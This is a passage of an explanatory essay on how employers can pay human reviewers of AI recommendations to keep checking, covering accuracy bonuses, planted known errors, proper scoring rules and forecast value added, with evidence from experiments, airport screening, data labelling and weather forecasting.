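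The paper reports the gain in overall accuracy as highly significant, but the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, chance would often produce a difference at least that large (p would be about 0.6). For the rise from 49.9% to 57.3%, the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.17. The paper's weighted test seems to treat each group of 60 as if it had many more people. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be convincing on any of these tests. There is therefore strong evidence that bonuses change what people click, but much weaker evidence that they improve decisions.

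An employer also couldn't target the bonus as well as the second table implies, because it would know in advance how confident the AI is but not which cases people are better at. On the pictures that carried a bonus, accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 52.4% for people on ordinary pay who saw the same pictures. Some pictures that are hard for an AI are also hard for people, and a bonus for those mostly leads to wasted effort.

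The targeted bonus also raised participants' ratings of their mental workload by about 0.4 points, from an average of 4.2 under ordinary pay. They finished fewer pictures, though the difference from ordinary pay could be due to chance. Multiplying pictures finished by accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay and 17.0 with the flat bonus. An employer that had to clear every case would need more staff and would have to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth their wages.

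### Errors made with confidence

A bonus tied to the AI's low confidence gives reviewers no reason to check for its confident errors. These errors are dangerous because neither the reviewer nor the employer has any warning of them. In the picture experiment, when the AI's confidence was 50% or more, participants on the targeted scheme did not do statistically significantly better than those on ordinary pay.

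The scheme needs an AI whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. Holstein and colleagues adjusted their AI's confidence scores to match before the experiment, and they warn that employers would have to check the match themselves. Even with a good match, an AI can make many of its errors on cases where it is confident, and a bonus on doubtful cases wouldn't lead anyone to find them. Jain and colleagues describe their AI's confidence as fairly well calibrated. Yet their figures imply that about 125 of its 236 errors were among the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident, rather than the 280 doubtful ones to which a bonus would apply.

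Extending the bonus to every sentence would probably have made things worse. The same figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the confident sentences, while the people's majority vote was right on about 82%. Replacing the AI's answers with the people's on those sentences would have more than doubled the mistakes. Reviewers would instead have to check the AI's confident answers and override them only on good evidence, which is a different job from solving cases independently.

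### Does accuracy pay make people question the AI?

Even if a targeted bonus can't cover confident errors, ordinary pay for accuracy might make reviewers more alert to them. Several recent experiments test this by giving people fluent but wrong answers with no sign of error.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give wrong answers on half of the questions where people could use it. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people with neither pay nor feedback. They also followed 92.2% of its correct answers, compared with 87.6% for the other group, so they were better at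 telling good advice from bad.

But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and a claims reviewer rarely gets feedback so quickly.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested financial incentives without feedback. In three experiments with about 2,500 people in total, participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. Everyone could decline to answer. Some participants won 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

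In the two experiments where people had to ask for the AI's answer, those playing for money asked less often, about 4.5 to 4.9 times in six questions compared with 5.3 to 5.4 for the others. Across all three experiments, money raised the share of correct answers among people with access to the AI from 7–11% to 14–17%. People without the AI were right 27–33% of the time, so the money offset only part of the drop in accuracy caused by bad advice.

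People were strongly drawn to a ready answer even when they could decline the question. In the second of these experiments, people with both the AI and money at stake declined only 8% of the questions and got 16% right. At 10 cents a question, that works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, which they could have avoided by leaving every answer blank. Even if an employer wants reviewers to pass difficult cases to a specialist, they may seldom do so once the AI has supplied an answer.

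Because the AI was nearly always wrong, these experiments can't show whether money would also have made people reject good advice. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) studied advice that was usually worth following. Almost 1,500 people estimated prices, about two-thirds of them with advice from an algorithm, and those who followed it more closely generally made better estimates. Compared with a fixed payment, both performance pay and prizes for beating other participants made people spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm, but neither made their final estimates reliably more accurate.

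The accept-or-solve model can explain both this result and the seemingly opposite one in the film experiments, where money made people rely on the AI less. Raising the stakes, γ + β, makes accuracy matter more relative to effort, so people should move towards whichever answer they think is better. This hasn't always happened. Greiner and colleagues contrast their result with experiments by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990), in which pay seemed to encourage people to work unproductively on their own when they should have used a helpful algorithm.

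Two other experiments found that a bonus made no difference to overreliance. Jain and colleagues offered some fact-checkers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Without assistance, those offered the bonus scored 67.1% on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those without it. But when participants could see the AI's reasoning and verdicts, its mistakes misled both groups equally. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told half of 192 participants about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people moved towards the AI's answer.

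Both bonuses were hard to earn. Raters in the first experiment were typically right about 70% of the time, so the 80% threshold may have looked out of reach. In the second, participants earned the bonus only if imitating how they had questioned the chatbot made the same chatbot at least ten percentage points more accurate on similar questions, and nobody achieved this. Where pay did change how people treated wrong advice, a small sum was attached to each answer. That fits the finding that Indian loan officers worked harder for an immediate bonus than for a delayed one, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the type of bonus explains the results. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how such studies pay participants, proposes guidelines for designing and documenting payments, which would make comparisons easier.

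All of this evidence comes from short tasks, mostly with online participants who were paid amounts that would hardly matter to a professional. Wrong AI answers were also far more common than in most jobs. The chatbot was wrong on half the questions for which Shaw and Nave's participants had it, whereas the confident verdicts in Jain and colleagues' study were wrong about once in 13. The same payment per correct answer would motivate much less checking at that lower error rate.

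An employer could still pay for independent answers on a small random sample of confident cases, with the AI's answer hidden. A 5% sample of the 1,638 confident sentences would contain about 82 sentences and six AI errors. If people did as well as the majority vote, they would get about 15 of the 82 wrong, so someone would have to examine each disagreement before changing a decision. The sample would let the employer estimate how often the AI's confident answers are wrong, but it wouldn't give reviewers a reason to question the other 95%. The employer could give them one by planting enough errors in their ordinary work that they expect to find some.

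## Planting known errors to keep reviewers checking

An employer can plant wrong recommendations among the AI's real ones, using cases where it already knows the right answer. If reviewers can't tell the planted errors from the AI's ordinary output, they have to check every case to catch them. Yin and colleagues use theorems to describe how accuracy pay collapses as AI improves, and they propose a bonus for catching planted errors as the remedy. Airports already run similar tests, as do companies that pay people to label data.

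### How the bonus works

For each case, the software shows the reviewer a planted error with probability ρ and the AI's real recommendation otherwise. The reviewer knows how common planted errors are but not which cases contain them. The employer pays a bonus of b dollars for each planted error the reviewer corrects, and nothing extra for ordinary cases.

As in the earlier example, let the catch rate equal the reviewer's effort e, and let effort cost the reviewer e²/2 dollars per case. The reviewer's average gain per case is then

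ρbe − e²/2

By the same calculation as before, the reviewer does best by choosing e = ρb, which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. With errors planted in 5% of cases and a $10 bonus, e is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. The reviewer catches half of the planted errors and half of the AI's real errors, because the two look the same. The average bonus is 0.05 × $10 × 0.5, or 25 cents per case.

| AI error rate | Average pay per case for catching half the errors, if the employer pays for correct answers | The same, if the employer pays for planted errors caught |
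|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.75 | $0.25 |
| 1% | $49.75 | $0.25 |
| 0.1% | $499.75 | $0.25 |

The last column leaves out base pay, the cost of making the planted errors and the time reviewers spend on them. A reviewer has to work through 1,000 cases to settle 950 real ones.

Yin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which effort can have other costs and reviewers can dislike risk. The reviewer increases effort until ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e), where μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to the reviewer, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the catch rate, and c′(e) is the cost of that extra effort. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this equation either.

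The scheme is cheap because a reviewer who copies the AI never earns the bonus. A copier does pass most of the cases in an ordinary spot check, because the AI got them right. In the earlier claims example, the copier did at least as well as the checker in about 28% of audits of 100 random claims. Three planted errors would separate the two more reliably, because the copier would always miss all three, while the checker, who catches 80% of errors, would do so less than 1% of the time.

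An employer can get the same effort with fewer planted errors and a larger bonus. Planting errors in 1% of cases and paying $50 for each one caught also gives e = 0.5 at an average of 25 cents per case. But over 200 cases, a reviewer who catches half of the errors would have a 37% chance of earning no bonus, compared with less than 1% under the original terms. Because the employer already knows the answers, it can pay bonuses immediately and avoid the delay that weakened the Indian loan officers' bonuses.

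The scheme also removes one reason to prefer a worse AI. In the earlier comparison of AIs with error rates of 2% and 10%, planting errors in 5% of cases and paying a $20 bonus would get reviewers to make full effort with either AI, at an average cost of $1 per case.

The employer still has to decide how much checking is worth paying for. If a wrong decision costs $1,000 and the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, catching half of its errors prevents an average of 50 cents of harm per case for a 25-cent bonus. If the AI is wrong in only 0.01% of cases, the same bonus prevents 5 cents of harm, and the employer would do better to accept the AI's answers.

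### Simulated reviewers

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in computer simulations. One simulation used survey data on whether Americans approved of the messages Joe Biden and Donald Trump put out after the 2020 election. A statistical model predicted each person's answer, and simulated workers corrected some of its mistakes. The aim was to estimate the approval rate as precisely as possible on a fixed budget, without counting the planted cases. The full method, which also chooses which predictions workers should check, needed about 80% less money than three standard methods to reach the same precision. In a second simulation, using protein data, it needed about 70% less.

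These savings depend on workers choosing their effort as the theory predicts, which the simulation assumed. The method still beat the alternatives in one variation where workers responded to the bonus only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected. But no people took part, so the simulations can't show whether real reviewers would respond to planted errors this way.

### Why people miss rare errors

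Planted errors might help even without a bonus, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airport security officers are more likely to miss weapons and bombs in X-ray images because so few bags contain any. They cite several experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, including one in which newly trained airport screeners missed rare targets.

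According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, this happens because screeners become readier to call a bag harmless when almost every bag is harmless. Showing them more threats should counter this tendency, but it would probably increase false alarms as well as catches.

Someone who spends less time looking for rare errors may also be acting rationally. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each further minute has the same chance of exposing an error that is still hidden. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. If 1% of drafts contain an error, a worker who weighs these times correctly should check each draft for only about 50 seconds, which gives a 15% chance of finding an error if there is one. If the employer also plants errors in 5% of drafts and the worker loses just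 as much by missing one, the best checking time rises to nearly ten minutes and the chance of finding an error to 86%.

That much checking would be wasteful, however. Over 1,000 ordinary drafts, it would take about 8,900 extra minutes and prevent seven errors, saving about 4,200 minutes. A worker who already cares about errors as much as the organisation does would check the right amount without planted errors. Planted errors are useful for reviewers who lose less from a missed error than the organisation does.

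Lijo also tested how beliefs about error rates affect checking, but the reviewer was an AI model. It checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions gave an error rate a tenth of the true one, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may not react so sharply, but the result illustrates why an employer should tell reviewers how often to expect an error.

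### Fake bombs in airport baggage

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. The system records which of these fake threats each screener catches. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of them on average, and earlier studies elsewhere found rates of about 80% to 90%.

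At many airports, under European Union rules, a screener whose catch rate is below a minimum must do extra training and pass a test before screening bags again. This rule uses catch rates to appraise screeners, but it isn't evidence about bonuses.

The evidence that fake threats help screeners find real ones is also indirect. Riz à Porta and colleagues support using fake threats by citing the research on rare targets and findings that feedback improves motivation and performance. Their own study measured how realistic the images look. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could hardly measure directly whether fake threats help screeners find them.

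In the study, 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the software had placed the threat badly or because no attacker would hide a weapon that way. Some guns, for example, lay in plain view on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

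Unrealistic images are probably easier to catch, so a score of 88% likely overstates the share of real threats screeners would find. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of a fake instead of a bomb. The scores still seem useful for comparing people, since screeners who catch more fake threats also do better in a certification test. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the fake threats in bags, but keeping some in trays so that screeners continue to look there. For the same reason, an employer that uses AI should plant some errors among the AI's high-confidence recommendations.

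### Test questions in data labelling

Companies that pay people to label data for AI systems often mix in gold questions, which are questions the company already knows the answers to. Workers usually can't tell which questions these are. In a variant called visible gold, workers learn afterwards how well they did.

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested this on workers who drew boxes around faces in pictures. Some pictures had as many as 14 faces, and accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. The researchers tried paying for each face, paying a bonus after the task, splitting the task into parts, having workers improve earlier answers, and giving them visible gold questions, which have known answers. Only visible gold improved quality. Accuracy rose further when they tested workers at the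 start and regularly afterwards, and tied warnings and bonuses to the results. The best version was 7.5% more accurate than a version without tests.

Feedback therefore helped where extra pay alone did not, though these workers had no AI answers to copy. An employer could give similar feedback to people who review AI output by showing them each planted error right after they make their decision.

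Many employers use test questions to set a pass mark. Ipeirotis (2011) objects that this gives good workers little reason to exceed it, and that employers end up dismissing people whose work falls below it but is still useful. He proposes paying according to measured quality instead. An airport's minimum catch rate has the same weakness, whereas a bonus for every planted error caught gives even good reviewers a reason to catch one more.

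In a mathematical analysis, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) find that when a worker's effort is fixed and safely above the pass mark, the chance of an unfair failure falls very quickly as the employer adds test questions. But a worker who expects a longer and more reliable test can reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then falls only as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by roughly 60%.

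Liu and colleagues conclude that a good test question looks like the rest of the work and has an answer that is certain. They compared two kinds of test question with 90 online workers, who were choosing the better of two AI responses. Some questions were obvious instructions, such as to select the first option. Others looked ordinary, but a model trained to predict human preferences predicted their answers with very high confidence. The ordinary-looking questions better separated accurate workers from inaccurate ones. This is good evidence that disguised tests identify careful workers, but it doesn't show that the tests made anyone more careful.

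### Making errors that reviewers can't recognise

Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to plant errors, and an employer can use both. The employer can alter the AI's recommendation, for example by changing a label or part of a text. It can do this at any time, but the altered recommendation may not resemble the AI's own mistakes. The employer can also reuse past cases in which a person corrected the AI's mistake. These mistakes are real, so they look realistic, but the employer may not have many of them.

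Both methods have further weaknesses. Past cases include only the mistakes that someone noticed, so reviewers' scores on them may overstate how many of the AI's subtler errors reviewers catch. Reviewers can easily expose an altered recommendation if they can put the same case to the AI again and compare the answers. They may also recognise a planted error they have seen before. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that workers flag repeated gold questions when the employer has only a small pool of them.

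The scheme still works, but less well, when reviewers can recognise some of the planted errors. If a reviewer believes that an ordinary-looking case has a smaller chance r of being a planted error, effort falls from ρb to rb. Suppose reviewers can recognise 34% of planted errors at a glance, the share of airport images that looked unrealistic. With errors planted in 5% of cases and a $10 bonus, only about 3.4% of the remaining cases contain a planted error, so reviewers catch about 34% of the AI's real errors instead of 50%. The employer's average bonus rises from 25 cents to 28 cents per case, because reviewers collect the full $10 for every planted error they recognise. If they could recognise every planted error, they would have no reason to check anything else.

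A planted error can be an imperfect imitation as long as finding it takes the same work as finding a real one. Yin and colleagues give the example of proofreading, where most of the effort is in reading the text carefully and correcting a mistake is easy. For numerical answers, the employer has to make the error too large for a careful reviewer to reasonably accept, but not so large that anyone would notice it.

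### Reviewers who override everything

The bonus described so far has a serious flaw when there are only two possible answers. A reviewer who overrides every recommendation corrects every planted error without opening a file. With errors planted in 5% of cases and a $10 bonus, this reviewer earns an average of 50 cents per case. A reviewer who checks as intended earns 25 cents and puts in effort worth 12.5 cents. The problem does not arise in the model, but only because the model leaves out false overrides.

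To fix this, the employer can add test cases in which the AI's recommendation is known to be right, and take away a bonus for each one the reviewer overturns. Suppose 200 cases include ten planted errors and ten of these test cases. Someone who overrides everything earns ten bonuses and loses them all. Someone who overrides half the cases at random earns about $9 on average, since the total bonus can't fall below zero. A reviewer who checks as intended earns about $50, or $25 after subtracting the cost of effort.

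But equal bonuses and deductions may still produce too many overrides. Half of the test cases contain an error, compared with perhaps 1% of real cases, so evidence strong enough to justify an override in a test may be far too weak in ordinary work. If there are as many correct test cases as planted errors, reviewers will demand the right amount of evidence when the deduction is

d = b(1 − p)/(pk)

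As before, p is the AI error rate and k is the harm of a missed error relative to that of a false override. The AI error rate therefore matters here, although it dropped out of the formula for effort. If p is 1% and the two mistakes do equal harm, the deduction has to be 99 times the bonus, or $990. Few reviewers could afford that. Adding correct test cases would allow a smaller deduction, but reviewers would then spend more of their time on tests.

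Making false overrides less harmful is more practical. When an airport screener suspects a threat, a second search follows, typically by hand and with equipment that detects traces of explosives, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. An insurer could likewise send each override to a second reviewer before it takes effect. If the second review costs $10 and reliably corrects false overrides, while a missed error does $1,000 of harm, k is 100. The deduction should then be about $9.90, almost the same as the bonus.

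### Planted errors in real decisions

A screener who misses a fake bomb does no harm because the bag contains no bomb, but an error planted in a live insurance claim could deny a patient treatment. Suppose an insurer plants errors in 50 of 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong on 1% of the rest, and reviewers catch half of all errors. The reviewers would correct about five of the AI's mistakes and miss 25 planted errors. If those 25 decisions took effect, the scheme would cause about five times as many wrong decisions as it prevented.

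The safest approach is to plant errors in copies of closed claims that can't trigger a payment or a refusal. The employer needs to know the right answer before it plants an error, and it is more likely to know it for a closed claim. It should also keep the results out of any data it uses to measure or train the AI.

Closed claims can't test everything a reviewer should do, though, because a reviewer who calls the clinic about one will soon discover that it is a test. If bonuses reward only errors visible in the file, multitask theory predicts that reviewers will read files more closely and make fewer calls. To prevent this, the employer could keep records of what clinics originally said about some of the test claims and supply them when reviewers ask to call.

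### Telling staff about the tests

Reviewers may feel entrapped if they discover that their employer has been deceiving them to see whether they make mistakes. But the employer can disclose the scheme and keep only the location of each error secret. In the model, the incentive depends on reviewers knowing how common planted errors are and what they earn for catching one. Yin and colleagues recommend fair wages and transparent policies for the people being tested.

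Staff are also more likely to accept the tests if the errors are realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect that screeners would see their scores as fairer and more motivating feedback if fewer of the images looked fake.

Punishing reviewers for missing a few planted errors would give them good reason to resent the scheme. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors has an 89% chance of missing at least one of ten. If the employer required seven catches out of ten, this reviewer would fail about 12% of the time. Requiring 35 out of 50 would reduce that to about 3%, so an employer should collect many results before questioning anyone's competence.

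Some work has too few clear answers for such a test. Where experts disagree, the employer can't plant an error because it has no right answer to compare with the reviewer's. Liu and colleagues point out that if careful people split evenly on a question, no one can tell from a reviewer's answer whether the reviewer thought about it or guessed. An insurer could plant only clear errors, such as a bill for the wrong knee, but reviewers could then earn every bonus without showing any judgment about whether an operation was medically necessary.

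## Paying for improvement on the AI's own answer

Employers can use planted errors to reward reviewers for finding clear mistakes, but judgment can also improve an answer that isn't clearly wrong. An AI might estimate a 90% chance that a claim is valid, while a reviewer who has called the clinic puts the chance at 60%. If the employer later learns whether the claim was valid, it can pay the reviewer based on how much more accurate their estimate was than the AI's.

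### Why honesty pays under a squared-error rule

The employer needs a payment formula under which reviewers do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Economists call this a proper scoring rule. The best-known example is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Let r be the reported probability that the claim is valid, and let x be 1 if the claim turns out to be valid and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

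1 − (r − x)²

A reviewer who believes 60% and reports 60% scores 0.84 if the claim is valid and 0.64 if it isn't, which averages 0.76. Copying the AI's 90% would score 0.99 or 0.19, an average of only 0.67. The honest report gains 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 gap between the two numbers. In general, a reviewer whose real belief is h expects a score of

1 − h(1 − h) − (r − h)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it disappears when r equals h.

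Squaring the distance between r and x is essential. If the score were 1 minus the plain distance, the same reviewer would average 0.52 for reporting 60% and 0.60 for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

If the employer pays $10 times the score, the honest report is worth 90 cents more than copying, but small disagreements are worth very little. A reviewer who believes 85% when the AI says 90% gains 0.0025, or 2.5 cents, by saying so, which may not be enough to justify typing the number. That does little harm, because a five-point correction seldom changes the decision.

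### Subtracting the AI's score

A reviewer who copies the AI still earns most of the money under this rule. The employer can fix that by subtracting the AI's score from the reviewer's and paying only for the difference.

| | Claim is valid | Claim isn't valid | Average for a reviewer who believes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Copy the AI's 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
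| Difference | −0.15 | +0.45 | +0.09 |

Copying now earns nothing. But the reviewer's report can't change the AI's score, so the honest report still earns 0.09 more than copying. Subtracting the AI's score saves money but gives the reviewer no more reason to make an effort.

Suppose a check reveals whether a claim is true and costs the reviewer 25 cents of effort. If the AI is wrong with probability p and gives its probabilities accurately, the check raises the average score by p(1 − p), with or without the subtraction. The table shows the multiplier the employer must apply to the score to make the check worthwhile, and what the employer then pays a reviewer who checks.

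| AI error rate | Multiplier needed | Average pay per claim | Average pay after subtracting the AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.78 | $2.78 | $0.25 |
| 1% | $25.25 | $25.25 | $0.25 |
| 0.1% | $250.25 | $250.25 | $0.25 |

The subtraction keeps the average cost low, but the stakes grow with the multiplier. In the last row, a reviewer who confidently overrides a correct recommendation loses about $250, which puts them in much the same position as the reviewers who faced large fines for missed errors.

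Even a sensible report can lose money. In the example, the reviewer who reports 60% loses money if the claim is valid, the outcome the reviewer considers more likely. The employer can't fix this by rounding negative payments up to zero, because anyone could then profit by disagreeing with the AI. A reviewer who fully agreed with the AI's 90% could report 0%, lose nothing if the claim was valid, and gain 0.81 if it wasn't.

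Adding a fixed sum to every payment would preserve the incentive to report honestly. But on the $10 scale, ruling out every possible loss would take $9.90 per claim, which is more than the $9.10 that a reviewer who copied the AI would have earned on average without the subtraction. Adding up the results over many cases is cheaper. After ten disagreements like the one in the table, a reviewer has a 17% chance of a net loss, but after 100 the chance is below 0.1%.

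The AI's stated probabilities also have to be accurate. If it gives its answers a 90% probability on claims where it is right only 80% of the time, a reviewer can change every 90 to 80 without opening a file and earn an average of 10 cents a claim. The first reviewer to do this has found an error the employer can use, but after that the employer should correct the AI's probabilities before using them as the baseline.

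### Reviewers who dislike risk

The quadratic score guarantees honest reports only from people who care about their average pay and not how much it varies. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and earns 100 times the quadratic score. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, and a cautious enough analyst will prefer that.

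Subtracting the AI's score from the reviewer's moves the safe answer from 50% to the AI's own number, because copying the AI then always pays zero. Cautious reviewers will therefore report a number between their own belief and the AI's, and the employer will see less disagreement than there is.

Liu and Saona derive rules that correct for this, but the employer has to know how much the reviewer dislikes risk. They also mention an older solution that doesn't require this knowledge: paying with chances to win a fixed prize. A score of 0.84 would give the reviewer an 84% chance of winning $10. Because the reviewer either wins the prize or doesn't, anyone who would rather win does best by making the chance as large as possible. For a reviewer who receives hundreds of small payments a month, most of the risk averages out anyway.

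### Rules that motivate checking

Many payment formulas make honest reporting the best strategy, but some give people much more reason to gather information than others. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the formula that gives the strongest incentive for effort when payments must stay between zero and a maximum. For a single yes-or-no question, the best formula offers a choice between two bets, with payments set so that someone who has done no work is indifferent between them.

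When an AI is 90% sure of its answer, the employer could let the reviewer choose between a bet that pays $1 if the AI is wrong and one that pays 11 cents if it is right. A reviewer who knows only what the AI says expects 10 cents from either bet. If a quick look at the file would move the reviewer's confidence in the AI's answer to either 85% or 95%, with equal chances, looking before choosing is worth an extra 2.8 cents on average. Under a quadratic score with the same $1 maximum, the look would be worth only a quarter of a cent. The bets have a much smaller advantage for a check that reveals the truth, which is worth 10 cents under the bets and 9 cents under the quadratic score.

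The two bets also avoid negative payments and the huge bill for copying. An employer whose AI is wrong 1% of the time could offer $25 for a correct bet against the AI and about 25 cents for a correct bet on it. Someone who never opens a file then earns 25 cents a claim on average, and someone who checks perfectly earns 50 cents. At an error rate of 0.1%, a $250 prize gives the same averages. The theorems of Yin and colleagues don't rule this out, because they concern pay that depends only on how many final answers are correct, and here, at a 1% error rate, a correct override earns 99 times as much as a correct acceptance.

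However, most of the pay for good work now comes from rare prizes. If the employer can afford to learn the right answer to only one claim in ten, the $25 prize has to rise to $250. A reviewer who caught every AI error in 1,000 claims would still have a 37% chance of winning no prize. Planted errors are more practical in this respect because the employer decides how many to plant.

The bets also show only whether the reviewer is more or less confident than the AI, not by how much. Li and colleagues note that adding a tiny amount of another proper scoring rule gives the reviewer a reason to report their exact confidence.

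To set the payments, the employer needs to know what a person would believe without doing any work. If the AI's stated probability is accurate, the employer can use that. When the employer doesn't know what the person would believe, the quadratic score is a reasonable fallback. Li and colleagues show that it always achieves at least a fixed fraction of what the best all-purpose rule could, and *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds settings in which it is the best choice.

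Li and colleagues developed their theory partly for students who grade each other's work on several criteria. When total pay is capped, adding up separate scores for each criterion can motivate far less effort than letting students choose, after doing the work, a single criterion to be scored on. Similarly, a claims reviewer could stake a day's bonus on the recommendation they are most sure is wrong. But a reviewer who finds one clear error in the morning would have no reason to look for another. The theory does not cover this problem because its students do either all of the work or none.

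### Forecast value added

Companies that forecast sales have compared people with software in this way for years. Typically, a program predicts next month's sales of each product from past sales, and planners then adjust some of the predictions. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) defines "forecast value added" as the change in accuracy due to a particular step or person. In its sample report, repeating the last period's sales gives an average error of 50%, the software reduces it to 40%, and managers' changes raise it to 42%, so the managers' value added is −2 percentage points.

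Gilliland, who worked for a company that sells forecasting software, describes several firms that used the measure. At Newell Rubbermaid, managers' changes also had an average value of −2 points. The mattress company Tempur-Pedic had required salespeople to adjust every forecast. Their manager instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer, and they stopped making changes for the sake of it. Cisco put the measure on senior managers' dashboards. These are the companies' own accounts, and none had a comparison group.

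The largest study of such adjustments, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), supports the salespeople's restraint. It covered more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and planners more often raised forecasts when sales were about to fall short of the software's forecast.

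An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), reports that planners at the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the software's forecasts, while those at the retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. In the table, each error is a percentage of actual sales.

| | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Adjusted in the wrong direction |
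|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% | 21% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, their choice of direction was about as accurate as a coin toss. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism. Planners seem to have had useful information when they expected bad news, but to have been too hopeful when they expected good news.

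The first row depends on how the company measures error. Raising forecasts made the manufacturers' average error worse but their median error slightly better, because a few forecasts were far too high. Percentage error also favors low forecasts, because a forecast can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount. Suppose sales are equally likely to be 50 or 150. A forecast of 100 has an average error of 67%, while a forecast of 50 has an average error of 33%. Planners paid by this measure would learn to forecast too low. An employer should therefore choose a proper score before tying forecast value added to pay, even if a cruder measure is good enough for finding wasted work.

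Comparing planners with each other can also be unfair. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, warns that managers may give the hard cases to particular planners, who may then have more opportunity to improve on the software or may face products that nobody can predict. Assigning products at random would make the comparison fairer, but it would waste what planners know about their own products.

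### Weather forecasters and the choice of baseline

Weather services publish similar comparisons, and the results depend heavily on which computer forecast is the baseline. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues examined two decades of forecasts from a US government center. For next-day rainfall of at least an inch, its forecasters did 20% to 40% better than two American models and, in later years, 5% to 15% better than a European one. But they did no better than a blend of several models, corrected for their usual biases, that was available about an hour before the forecasters' own forecast. As with the sales planners, the forecasters generally improved temperature forecasts a lot when they made big changes, of 8°F or more.

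A bonus measured against one of the American models would therefore have paid the forecasters well, and one measured against the blend would have paid them nothing. The US National Hurricane Center has had the same argument about its own staff. It calculates skill as

100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for a storm's track is a simple model that uses data on how past storms moved and how this one is moving, but none on the current atmosphere. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 72% against this baseline for the center's Atlantic track forecasts two days ahead. Some critics wanted forecasters judged against a blend of modern models instead. The center keeps the simple model because its errors help show how hard a season was to predict, though Cangialosi and colleagues concede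 it is probably less useful for a single storm.

Forecasters no longer lead by the stricter standard. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AI model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better than they did for forecasts of 12 to 72 hours. By early September 2026, it was ahead by as much as 30% on five-day forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

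The fair baseline for pay is what the reviewer had on screen when they decided, because a weaker one would pay them for the computer's work. But this baseline keeps improving. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), an AI agent makes the adjustments to software forecasts that sales planners used to make. If an employer adopts such a system, its planners will add less value over this baseline even if they work as well as before, so the employer should expect to renegotiate their bonus.

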